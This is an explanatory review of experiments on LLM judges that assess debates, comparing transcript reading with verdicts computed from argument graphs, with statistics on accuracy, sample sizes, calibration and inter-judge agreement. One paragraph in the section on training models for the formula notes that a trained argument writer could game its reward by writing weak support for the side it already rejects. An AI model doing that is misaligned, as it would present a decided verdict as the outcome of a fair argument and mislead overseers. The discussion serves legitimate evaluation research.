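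In these experiments, the arguments are passages that a search returned for a question or claim. A model marks which passages contradict each other, and a decision model scores how credible each passage is. The more credible passage in a contradicting pair attacks the other, and the grounded labelling then determines which passages are accepted. The judge reads every passage with its credibility score, plus a list of the accepted passages, but does not see the graph's links. The table compares this judge with the same model reading only the passages.

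| Dataset | Passages per question | Passages only | With scores and list of accepted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 5 | 76.92% | 79.05% |
| CONFACT | 10 | 78.23% | 80.33% |
| AVeriTeC | 5 | 76.50% | 75.88% |
| AVeriTeC | 10 | 78.00% | 77.89% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 5 | 84.42% | 81.00% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 10 | 83.00% | 82.00% |

The extra information made the model more accurate on CONFACT, a collection with conflicting sources, and slightly less accurate on the other two collections. Han and colleagues also tested each kind of information separately on CONFACT with ten passages. Accuracy was 78.23% with neither kind, 76.72% with only the list of accepted passages, 78.52% with only the credibility scores, and 80.33% with both. The changes from 78.23% amount to about 2 to 13 questions out of roughly 610, so they could easily be noise.

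The graph often gave the model no useful information because the grounded labelling accepted every passage. With ten passages, this happened for 73% of the questions in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. Han and colleagues therefore tried using the scores and the list only when the graph rejected at least one passage. This beat using the passages alone in all six comparisons, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. But they chose the rule after looking at results on the same datasets, and the largest gain amounts to about six questions, so the rule needs testing on new data.

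*Can LLMs Really Judge?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same gap. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that a growing debate transcript adds noise to a model's judgement, and that debating models tend to settle on the majority view. Their method keeps only the best-supported rationale for each answer, so it tests a shorter selection of arguments with no links between them. They report that models remained vulnerable to plausible misinformation on knowledge questions and showed some fragile ability to tell good reasoning from bad on reasoning tasks. The abstract gives no accuracy figures comparing the selected rationales with the full debate, so it doesn't establish that the selection improves verdicts.

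*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same debates in two ways. In the first, models read the full text and rank the arguments. In the second, they score how strongly each argument attacks each of the others, and a formula turns the scores into a ranking. The experiment can't show which way is more accurate, because it measures how much different models agree and the debates have no correct answers. *ART* (2026) reports that trees of supporting and attacking arguments make claim verification more accurate than direct prompting does. But a model writes all of the arguments, so there is no debate transcript to compare the trees with.

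### How many debates a fair comparison needs

A study that gave one judge both formats would need more debates than most debate experiments have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two systems on the same set. Let *d* be the share of debates on which the two formats lead to different verdicts, and *δ* the true difference in accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, with one run per format, the formula becomes

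$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ*. With a difference of 3 points and verdicts that differ on 15% of debates,

$$n=7.85\times\frac{0.15-0.0009}{0.0009}\approx 1{,}300.$$

The table shows how the number changes with other assumptions.

| Debates with different verdicts | To detect 1.15 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
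|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,900 | 860 | 310 |
| 15% | 8,900 | 1,300 | 460 |
| 25% | 14,800 | 2,200 | 780 |

At 15%, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected with the 2,186 instances Han and colleagues used is about 2.3 points. The largest gain they found for the graph-reading judge over the text-only one was about half that. With 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task in 2024, the difference would have to be about 9 points to be detected.

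The 15% is an assumption, and the verdicts could differ on fewer debates than that. When Elasky and colleagues gave judges either the full debate or just its opening, the verdicts differed on only 0.8% to 5.9% of questions. Those versions share much of their text, so a transcript and a graph would probably lead to different verdicts more often. If the verdicts differed on only 6% of debates, about 515 debates would be enough to detect a 3-point difference in accuracy.

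Using the same debates for both formats greatly reduces the number needed. With a separate set for each format and accuracy of about 75%, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,300 debates per format. Averaging several runs of the judge on each debate also makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that two models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing the results lowers that to 8 points, and averaging repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Setting the model's temperature to 0 makes the answers repeatable, but it doesn't replace averaging, because Miller shows that it can increase the variation between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

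The choice of statistical test matters less, as long as the test is paired. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the standard McNemar test and its mid-p variant need almost the same number of pairs, while the exact conditional version needs more.

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the debates are independent. Several questions about one story, or several debates on one motion, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The Wikipedia set has the same problem, because its 500 instances consist of two claims about each of 250 discussions. One claim names the decision the editors made and the other names one they didn't make, so a model that gets the first right will usually get the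 second right too.

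## Is the verdict more accurate when a formula computes it from the graph?

When Han and colleagues gave a model and DF-QuAD the same graphs, DF-QuAD's verdicts matched the recorded winners of the debates more often than the model's did. Other studies have compared computed verdicts with true answers, but mostly on single claims and exam questions rather than debates. In those tests, computed verdicts were usually about as accurate as simpler ways of using the same model. They were clearly less accurate when the formula could not start from a model's own estimate of the answer.

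### How ArgLLM turns a claim into a verdict

The simplest system of this kind is ArgLLM, from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It labels a claim true or false in four steps:

1. A model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or declines if it can't find a convincing one. In the deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those two, which makes six arguments in all.
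2. The model scores each argument from 0% to 100%, based on whether the argument is true and how well it supports or attacks its target. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength.
4. The system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

One model writes both sides here, so there are no debaters. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, for example, the model (Mixtral) scored the supporting argument at 0.85 and the attacking one at 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The reported strength is 0.75, which requires a starting score of about 0.71. Mixtral had therefore probably rated the claim as likely to be true before the formula was applied, although it answered "false" when asked directly.

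With two arguments and a neutral start, the formula does little more than pick the argument with the higher score, as any sensible rule would. Replacing DF-QuAD with the quadratic energy semantics changed none of the accuracy figures for this version.

A confident estimate is hard to overturn, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. An estimate of 0.8 falls below 0.5 only if the attacking argument's score exceeds the supporting argument's by more than 0.375.

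### ArgLLM against direct questions

The experiments used three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exams. The table gives average accuracy in percent for seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o mini. The averages are based on figures reported as whole percentages, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

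| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Ask for an estimate and threshold it | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two arguments | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, six arguments | 67.4 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, two arguments | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |
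| ArgLLM, estimated start, six arguments | 72.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 |

The third row is the most useful control because it uses the model's estimate without any arguments or formula. Adding DF-QuAD and two arguments to that estimate raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while adding DF-QuAD and six arguments lowered it by 0.3 points. When the formula started from a neutral score instead of the estimate and used two arguments, accuracy was about 5 points lower than with the estimate alone.

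Step-by-step reasoning beat the best version of ArgLLM in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, lost in 4 and tied in 1. The pattern held for GPT-4o, a stronger model tested only on MedClaim. It was right 85% of the time when asked directly or told to reason step by step. Using ArgLLM with two arguments, it was right 83% of the time with an estimated starting score and 74% with a neutral one.

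The largest gains over the estimate alone may be partly due to the choice of prompts. The researchers picked the prompts that worked best on average for Mistral and Mixtral on separate claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. In the main tests on those two datasets, adding two arguments raised accuracy by about 2 points for Mistral and Mixtral but by less than half a point for the other five models.

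### A formula and a judge on the same discussion

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup closer to a debate. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each given a different expert role, answer a question. Each expert then gives reasons for or against every answer, the other experts review those reasons, and the expert who gave them replies to any criticism. The system discards near-duplicate arguments.

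Each answer becomes the root claim of its own graph. A coordinating model scores every argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and averages the three scores to get the argument's base score. The DF-QuAD formula then computes the strength of each answer from its graph. The strongest answer wins, so no answer has to reach a fixed threshold.

The coordinating model also acts as a judge. As judge, it receives the competing answers and a compressed transcript of the discussion, but not the graph or its scores. Its verdict and the one computed from the graph therefore cover the same discussion, and both can be checked against the true answers.

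The table gives accuracy in percent for three methods that don't use the judge. The majority vote is over three step-by-step answers. The fourth column gives the accuracy of choosing the answer with the highest base score, which is its score before any other argument has an effect. These values are calculated from how many answers the graph corrected and how many it spoiled. The last column shows how many questions the judge and the formula answered differently. MuSR is a collection of long reasoning problems in story form.

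| Benchmark | Questions | Majority of three | Highest base score | Computed verdict | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 500 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 41 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 16 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 500 | 82.4 | 87.4 | 88.2 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 45.9 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 27 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 13 |
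| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 11 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 53.2 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 16 |

Over all 2,454 questions, the computed verdict was right on 56 more than the majority vote, a lead of 2.3 percentage points. Half of that lead came without using the graph, since picking the answer with the highest base score was right on 28 more questions than the vote. Applying the formula to the arguments then corrected 84 answers and made 56 correct ones wrong, which added the other 28. This second gain is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's *z* = 2.37), but it is only 1.1 points.

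The majority vote was also a weak baseline. Jin and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so repeated answers from GPT-4o mini probably varied too little for voting to correct many errors. The vote used the same number of answers as ARGORA but fewer model calls. With three experts who give three different answers, ARGORA needs about 21 calls before any rebuttals or scoring.

The computed verdict lost its lead over the majority vote when Jin and colleagues repeated five of the benchmarks with a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, using five experts and a majority of five answers. Voting helped this model much more, and the two methods were each right on about 1,050 of 1,454 questions. The graph still beat the highest base score by 23 questions, but 14 of those came from team allocation.

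The judge and the formula disagreed on 136 of the 2,454 questions (5.5%) in the GPT-4o mini runs, so their overall accuracy differed by at most 5.5 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, it differed by at most 2.4 points.

There is little evidence about whether the judge or the formula is right when they disagree. In one test, Jin and colleagues let the judge overrule the formula whenever deleting one link from a graph would make the judge's answer win and bring the formula's scores closer to the judge's. On MMLU-Pro, overruling the formula corrected three wrong answers and made three correct answers wrong. On team allocation, it made five correct answers wrong and corrected none. The formula was right on 8 of these 11 questions and the judge on 3, but 11 questions are far too few to generalize from.

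The override rule in the main experiments is more cautious. The judge can override the formula only if it is at least as confident in its answer as the formula is in its own, and the rule penalizes deletions that change many strengths in the graph. Compared with the formula alone, this lost one correct answer on MMLU-Pro, gained two on MedQA and one on GPQA Diamond, and left the other totals unchanged. The net gain was only 2 answers out of 2,454.

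### Arguments from several models

In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined arguments from different models and compared the result with a judge that read debate transcripts. In the computed version, two small open models each write up to three arguments about a claim, and a deeper version adds up to three more about each of those arguments. GPT-4o mini scores the arguments and rates the claim itself, and the DF-QuAD formula then computes the verdict.

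In the debates, the same two small models argued for three rounds, one defending the right label and the other the wrong one, and GPT-4o mini judged the transcript. Each pair debated in four arrangements, which varied who spoke first and who defended the right label. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three pairs drawn from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, on new test sets from the ArgLLM datasets.

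| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o mini judges a debate, average of four arrangements | 74.0 | 68.9 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o mini judges a debate, best arrangement | 82.9 | 76.9 | 65.2 |
| Computed verdict, one level of arguments | 81.9 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Computed verdict, two levels | 81.5 | 79.7 | 71.1 |

With one level of arguments, the computed verdict was about 8 to 10 points more accurate than the average debate. The average is a fairer comparison than the best debate arrangement, because nobody can choose the best one without knowing which label is right.

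However, without any arguments, GPT-4o mini did about as well as the computed verdict on the first two datasets and better on MedClaim. The debates between weaker models made it less accurate, and the formula mostly avoided that loss. A likely reason is that DF-QuAD, unlike the debate judge, starts from GPT-4o mini's own rating of the claim, and poor arguments can change that rating only by a limited amount.

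GPT-4o mini's initial rating of the claim accounts for a large part of the result. In a version with all three small models, Ng and colleagues found that starting the claim at this rating instead of at 0.5 raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points. With a start of 0.5 and one level of arguments, accuracy was 71.5% on TruthfulClaim, 69.5% on StrategyClaim and 58.0% on MedClaim, even though GPT-4o mini still scored every argument.

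The computed verdict also required more input to GPT-4o mini, about 3,800 tokens per claim with one level of arguments and 12,400 with two, compared with about 490 for a debate. Most of that input came from scoring each argument in a separate prompt. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would cut the input by 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

### Training models for the formula

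ArgLLM, ARGORA and MArgE use models not trained to write or score arguments for DF-QuAD. Freedman and colleagues trained models to do both, with the claim's base score fixed at 0.5.

They train the scorer in two stages. It first learns to reproduce the scores that the original language model gives. It then sees claims labelled true, false or uncertain, and training adjusts the argument scores so that the claim's final strength moves toward 1, 0 or 0.5. This works because DF-QuAD is differentiable almost everywhere, which means that the training process can calculate how a small change in each score would change the result. For a supporting argument with score $s_i$, while the claim starts at 0.5,

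$$\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial s_i}=0.5\prod_{j\ne i}(1-s_j),$$

where the product covers the other supporting arguments. If one of those already has a score of 0.9, raising $s_i$ by 0.1 raises the claim's strength by at most 0.005. A scorer therefore learns little about an argument that appears beside a very strong one on the same side.

The argument writer learns by reinforcement, with the scorer fixed. It writes several sets of arguments for each claim and receives a reward based on the final strength *v*. If the claim is true and the threshold for "true" is *β*, the reward is

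$$R=\begin{cases}100 & \text{if } v\ge\beta,\\ 200\,v/\beta-100 & \text{if } v<\beta.\end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a strength of 0.3 scores 0 and a strength of 0.6 scores the full 100. Similar rules apply to false and uncertain claims.

Freedman and colleagues report that their method beat other argument-based methods on two datasets and was competitive with models that predict the label directly. Training may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost with a neutral start.

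The reward also encourages the writer to argue weakly for the wrong side. A writer that recognizes a false claim could earn a high reward by writing weak support for it and strong attacks on it. The formula would then produce the correct verdict, but the writer would already have decided it when choosing the arguments.

### Arguments, model calls or the formula

A verdict computed from the graph can be more accurate because of the extra arguments, the extra model calls that produce and score them, or the formula that combines them. Most comparisons change all three at once.

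| Comparison | Arguments | Model calls | Gain for the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM: estimate alone, then with two arguments and DF-QuAD | Added | Added | 0.3 points |
| ARGORA: majority vote, then computed verdict | Added | Added | 2.3 points with GPT-4o mini, about 0 with GPT-5 mini |
| ARGORA: highest base score, then computed verdict | Added | Added | 1.1 points with GPT-4o mini, 1.6 with GPT-5 mini |
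| MArgE: vote over separate graphs, then one merged graph | Same | Same | 1.0 to 6.4 points |
| Han and colleagues: graph-reading judge, then DF-QuAD | Same | One fewer | 3.3 points |

Adding a second level of arguments while keeping the formula the same had small and inconsistent effects. In ArgLLM, it raised average accuracy by 1.1 points with a neutral start and lowered it by 0.6 with an estimated start. In MArgE, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with a neutral start and raised it by 0.9 when GPT-4o mini rated the claim. A second level also requires more calls, so these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of the extra arguments from that of the extra calls.

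MArgE has the best control for the effect of extra model calls. Ng and colleagues compared two methods that both had the three small models write arguments and GPT-4o mini score them. One method built a separate graph for each model, computed a verdict from each graph and took the majority. The other merged the arguments into one graph, and it was more accurate in all 12 comparisons. Because both methods produced and scored arguments in the same way, this advantage did not come from more arguments or more calls.

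Merging the graphs can help because voting ignores how strong each model's case is. In an invented example, one model gives a single supporting argument scored at 0.8, and two others each give an attacking argument scored at 0.1. With a neutral start, the separate graphs give the claim scores of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, so "false" wins the vote by two to one. The merged graph gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.19), or about 0.81, so the verdict is "true".

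MArgE shows that combining arguments before reaching a verdict can beat voting on verdicts afterwards, but not that a formula combines them better than a judge would. Han and colleagues tested that most directly, but they checked verdicts against recorded winners. ARGORA checked them against true answers, and its judge and formula worked from the same discussion, but the judge read a compressed version without the scores.

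The choice of formula can matter too. On GPQA Diamond with GPT-4o mini, DF-QuAD corrected 12 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, while the quadratic energy semantics corrected 15 and made 6 wrong on the same graphs. Accuracy rose from 45.0% to 48.0%. Jin and colleagues identified the better formula by checking against the correct answers, so someone using the system on new questions would not know which to choose.

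### The case for verdicts that people can inspect

A computed verdict might be worth having even if it is no more accurate. A model's explanation of its own verdict may not describe what led to that verdict. A computed verdict follows entirely from the arguments, links and scores, so a person can trace it, change a number and see the result.

For example, ArgLLM, running on Mixtral, wrongly labelled a claim from StrategyClaim as false because it had scored an attacking argument at 0.9, even though the argument contained a fallacy. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict to "true". A person could also point out the fallacy to an ordinary model judge, but that would not guarantee that the verdict moved in the right direction.

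A program can also find the arguments most worth checking. ARGORA deletes each link in turn, recomputes the strengths and reports any deletion that would change the winner, without calling a model again. It also reports the winning margin. In an illustration from Jin and colleagues, one answer rises from a base score of 0.55 to 0.71 and beats another that falls from 0.72 to 0.69. A reviewer would see that the arguments reversed the original order and that a small scoring error could reverse it again.

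The main objection is that the scores still come from a model. A reviewer can trace how a score of 0.9 affected the verdict, but not why the model gave that score. Jin and colleagues found that models often scored arguments above 0.8 regardless of quality, so they told the model that 0.5 was normal and that most scores should fall between 0.30 and 0.70. The scores therefore depend partly on one instruction in the prompt.

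The objection is strongest for the claim's own base score. In both ArgLLM and MArgE, letting a model rate the claim raised accuracy more than adding another level of arguments. But the model gives that rating directly, without arguments, so a reviewer can change it but can't see the reasons for it. Fixing the score at 0.5 keeps all the reasons for the verdict in the graph, but lowers accuracy in untrained systems.

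A person who changes a score improves the verdict only if they judge the argument better than the model did. That is plausible for a fallacy in a short argument, but less so for a technical claim the person can't check. ArgLLM, ARGORA and MArgE all leave tests with people to future work, so their experiments don't show how often reviewers would find a wrong score or change a right one.

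## Are verdicts from argument graphs better calibrated and more consistent?

There is no good evidence that argument graphs make verdicts better calibrated. The evidence on consistency is stronger. When judge models score individual attacks and a formula combines the scores, the resulting rankings of the arguments agree across models about twice as closely as when each model ranks the arguments directly. However, models can agree on a wrong ranking.

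### How to measure calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 should be true. A supervisor could then accept the confident verdicts and check the doubtful ones. Accuracy doesn't show whether that would be safe, because two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how confident they are when wrong.

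To measure calibration error, sort the *n* claims into groups by the confidence the judge gave them. If group *k* has $n_k$ claims with an average confidence of $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of them are true, then

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|p_k-o_k|.$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ in each claim and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

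$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score. Suppose a system gives ten claims a confidence of 0.8 and six of them are true. Its calibration error is 0.2, and its Brier score is (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28. If it had given all ten claims 0.6, it would have reached the same verdicts with a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. A claim given 0.5 adds 0.25 whether or not it is true, so a system that gave every claim 0.5 would score 0.25, better than the overconfident system's 0.28.

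The Brier score depends on more than calibration. If every claim in a group has the same confidence, that group's score is

$$(p_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k).$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small when the system separates true claims from false ones, and it can't be larger than 0.25. A Brier score clearly above 0.25 is therefore a sign of miscalibration, but a system that scores below 0.25 could still be miscalibrated.

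### Why a strength of 0.81 is not a probability

In the holiday debate, DF-QuAD gave the Bali proposal a strength of 0.81. This number depends on the choice of formula, so it does not necessarily mean an 81% chance that Bali is the right choice, even though *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* labels the final strength as "confidence" in its illustration of a verdict.

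The quadratic energy semantics adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. In the notation used for DF-QuAD,

$$E=\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_j-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i,\qquad h=\frac{E^2}{1+E^2},$$

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\tau+(1-\tau)\,h & \text{if } E\ge 0,\\ \tau-\tau\,h & \text{if } E<0.\end{cases}$$

Han and colleagues' side-by-side comparison shows that the two rules differ only in how they combine the arguments and how far the result moves the base score. In the holiday debate, the expedited service (0.7) lowers the passport objection from 0.6 to 0.40. The warm weather (0.8) then outweighs the objection by 0.40, so *h* is about 0.14 and Bali ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57. Both rules give the same verdict, but the other rule's strength of 0.81 looks like a clear win, while 0.57 looks almost like a tie.

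Neither rule uses data on how often proposals with this kind of support turn out to be right. If the true share were 70%, DF-QuAD would be overconfident and quadratic energy underconfident. From a neutral start, one perfect supporting argument raises a claim's strength to 1 under DF-QuAD but only to 0.75 under quadratic energy. A system that used quadratic energy with a neutral start and just one argument on each side could therefore never express more than 75% confidence in a verdict.

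The two rules can also give different verdicts. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter at 0.9 and two attackers at 0.5 each. DF-QuAD combines the attackers into 0.75 and accepts the claim at 0.575. Quadratic energy adds them to get 1.0 and rejects the claim at 0.495.

Each base score rates one argument separately, so it isn't a probability for the root claim either. An argument can be valid without settling the claim. The two scores in the Kepler example, 0.85 and 0.70, don't have to add up to 1, because a claim can have good arguments on both sides.

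One could adjust for this by using labelled debates to measure what share of claims at each strength are true, then replacing the strength with that share. The adjustment would have to be repeated for each formula, model and type of debate.

### Uncertainty estimates inside ArgLLM

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways to obtain the base scores of ArgLLM's arguments:

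- **Direct prompting** asks the model for a score, as the original ArgLLM does.
- **Semantic entropy** has the model write ten versions of the argument and groups those with the same meaning. The more evenly the versions spread over different meanings, the lower the confidence.
- **Eccentricity** uses ten versions too, and measures how far they lie from their centre on a map based on which versions imply one another.
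- **LUQ** averages how far the ten versions imply rather than contradict one another.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the three ArgLLM datasets, with one or two levels of arguments and with a neutral or an estimated starting score for the claim. There were 36 configurations, each with 500 claims. The main measure was accuracy. Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method.

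The three sampling methods test whether a model keeps writing the same argument, not whether the argument is good, and a model can repeat a common misconception ten times. The methods' raw scores also had to be converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues sorted the scores into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups over the scale, so about as many arguments ended up near 0 as near 1, regardless of the arguments' quality. They say this step probably hurt the sampling methods' calibration and performance.

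Zhou and colleagues also report Brier scores, treating the claim's final strength as the probability that it is true. Of the 36 configurations, direct prompting had the best score in 18, LUQ in 9, semantic entropy in 7 and eccentricity in 2. They take their results as evidence that confidence scores from direct prompting can be well calibrated. But direct prompting's Brier score was above 0.25 in 11 configurations, although in three of those the difference from 0.25 was small enough that it could be noise.

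The table gives the results for direct prompting, averaged over the three datasets and both depths.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral start | Accuracy, estimated start | Brier score, neutral start | Brier score, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 62.0% | 0.237 | 0.282 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.9% | 67.2% | 0.263 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.8% | 75.7% | 0.200 | 0.175 |

Starting from the model's own estimate made all three models more accurate on average, but only GPT-4o mini's Brier score improved. Llama's Brier score got worse on every dataset and at both depths. On StrategyClaim with one level of arguments, Llama was right 60% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.324, which is what a system with that accuracy would get if it gave every verdict 89% confidence. Llama's scores probably got worse because its estimates were overconfident and pushed its wrong verdicts, as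 well as its right ones, further from 0.5.

A method can have higher accuracy but a worse Brier score. For Gemma on MedClaim, with a neutral start and two levels of arguments, direct prompting was right 57.6% of the time and semantic entropy 54.6%. But direct prompting's confidence was much less reliable, with a Brier score of 0.328 compared with 0.244 for semantic entropy (lower is better).

These results come from small models, with one run per configuration. They include no judge without a graph, so we can't tell from them whether ArgLLM is better calibrated than the same model asked directly. Han and colleagues' results give some reason to be cautious about strong estimates, because in debates where the decision model was confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and added 33.

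### Whether beliefs about related claims fit together

Researchers can check a model's probabilities for coherence even when nobody knows which claims are true. If a model gives a 70% chance that Bali will be warm, it should give a 30% chance that it won't be. It should also give at most a 70% chance that Bali will be both warm and dry, since that can't be more likely than Bali being warm.

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested this with claims whose truth is uncertain. GPT-4o wrote the claims, along with a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each, and people checked them. Seven models then gave probabilities for 400 claims and their variants, though GPT-4o was tested on only 100 because of cost. Freedman and Toni compared direct prompting, step-by-step prompting and ArgLLM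 with six arguments and an estimated starting score. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

| Test | Direct prompting | Step by step | ArgLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the more specific claim a lower probability | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Gave the more general claim a higher probability | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Claim and negation missed a total of 100% by more than 10 points | 73% | 73% | 71% |
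| Claim and negation missed a total of 100% by more than 15 points | 64% | 64% | 62% |

Higher percentages are better in the first two rows, and lower percentages are better in the last two. Arguments made almost no difference on average, but results for individual models changed a lot in both directions. With ArgLLM, the share of Llama 3's claims that missed 100% by more than 10 points fell from 94% to 72%. For the first version of Gemma, it rose from 66% to 84%. GPT-4o mini ordered related claims 6 to 7 points better with ArgLLM than with direct prompting in both tests.

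The comparison somewhat disadvantages ArgLLM. Freedman and Toni averaged five answers per claim for the two prompting methods but ran ArgLLM only once, because it needs many more model calls. Averaging removes some random error and breaks ties, which counted as failures in the first two tests.

DF-QuAD did not cause the mismatch between claims and their negations. Suppose a claim starts at *τ* and its negation at 1 − *τ*, and the same arguments serve both, with support and attack swapped at the root. If the claim's support is stronger than the attack on it by *g*, the two strengths are

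$$\sigma=\tau+(1-\tau)g,\qquad \sigma'=(1-\tau)-(1-\tau)g=1-\sigma,$$

which always add up to 1. In the holiday debate, "Don't go to Bali" would get 0.19. ArgLLM lacks this property in practice because the model writes and scores a new set of arguments for the negation. Reusing the graph would guarantee that the two strengths add up to 1, but it would not make either of them more accurate.

Coherence is also a weaker requirement than calibration. A judge that gave Bali 0.81 and its negation 0.19 would be coherent even if Bali were always the wrong choice. Since Freedman and Toni's claims have no truth labels, their experiment measures coherence but not calibration or accuracy.

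### How GRASP makes judge models agree

Consistency can also mean that different judges reach the same result. An argument ranking that changes with the choice of model partly reflects that model's preferences. Misra and colleagues tested whether judges agree more when they assess one attack at a time and a fixed rule ranks the arguments.

Five models wrote arguments on 50 debate motions. In one setting, the models wrote independently, producing 40 arguments per motion. In the other, a model debated itself over several turns, producing 20 arguments per debate. Six different models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, served as judges.

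For GRASP, a judge scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1, according to how strongly the first attacks the second. A set of 40 arguments has 1,560 such pairs. Let $W_{ij}$ be the score for argument *i*'s attack on argument *j*. GRASP then totals the attacks on each argument ($A_j$) and its defences ($B_j$), giving more weight to those that come from stronger arguments, and computes the argument's strength $s_j$ from the two totals:

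$$A_j=\sum_i s_i W_{ij},\qquad B_j=\sum_{i,k} s_k W_{ki}W_{ij},\qquad s_j=\frac{1+\beta B_j}{1+\alpha A_j}.$$

The denominator grows with the attacks on an argument, and the numerator grows with its defences, which are attacks on its attackers. In the main experiments, *α* was 1 and *β* was 0.6. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and a program repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing.

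If each attack in the holiday debate gets a score of 1, the expedited service stays at 1 because nothing attacks it. The passport objection falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Bali has one defender and one weakened attacker, so it ends at (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.07. These strengths can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. There are also no base scores or support links, so the warm weather doesn't raise Bali's strength.

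The table shows the average Kendall correlation between the rankings from different judges.

| Method | Independent arguments | Multi-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge ranks the arguments | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| The judge ranks them after reading a definition of the criterion | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| The judge scores the attacks and GRASP ranks the arguments | 0.62 | 0.63 |

When judges ranked the arguments themselves, two judges put about a third of pairs of arguments in opposite orders. With GRASP, that share fell to 19%. The gain was smaller at the top of the ranking. The overlap between two judges' top three arguments rose from 39% to 51% for independent arguments and from 41% to 49% for multi-turn debates.

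In one debate that Misra and colleagues chose as an illustration, an argument for requiring search warrants ranked first under GRASP for five judges and second for the sixth. When judges ranked the arguments directly, it placed anywhere from 5th to 20th.

The second row of the table shows a test of whether the judges disagreed only because they had different ideas of a strong argument. The prompt told them to rank an argument higher if other arguments answered the attacks on it, and to ignore truth, style and persuasiveness. Agreement rose slightly on independent arguments but almost disappeared on multi-turn debates. The judges still had to find the attacks themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would agree if they all read the same serialized graph.

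### Agreement does not show that a ranking is right

A shared rule can produce agreement without good judgement. If the arguments were ranked alphabetically for every judge, the correlation between judges would be 1. GRASP uses more relevant information than that, but if all the judges overrate the same kind of attack, its rule will give them all the same wrong ranking.

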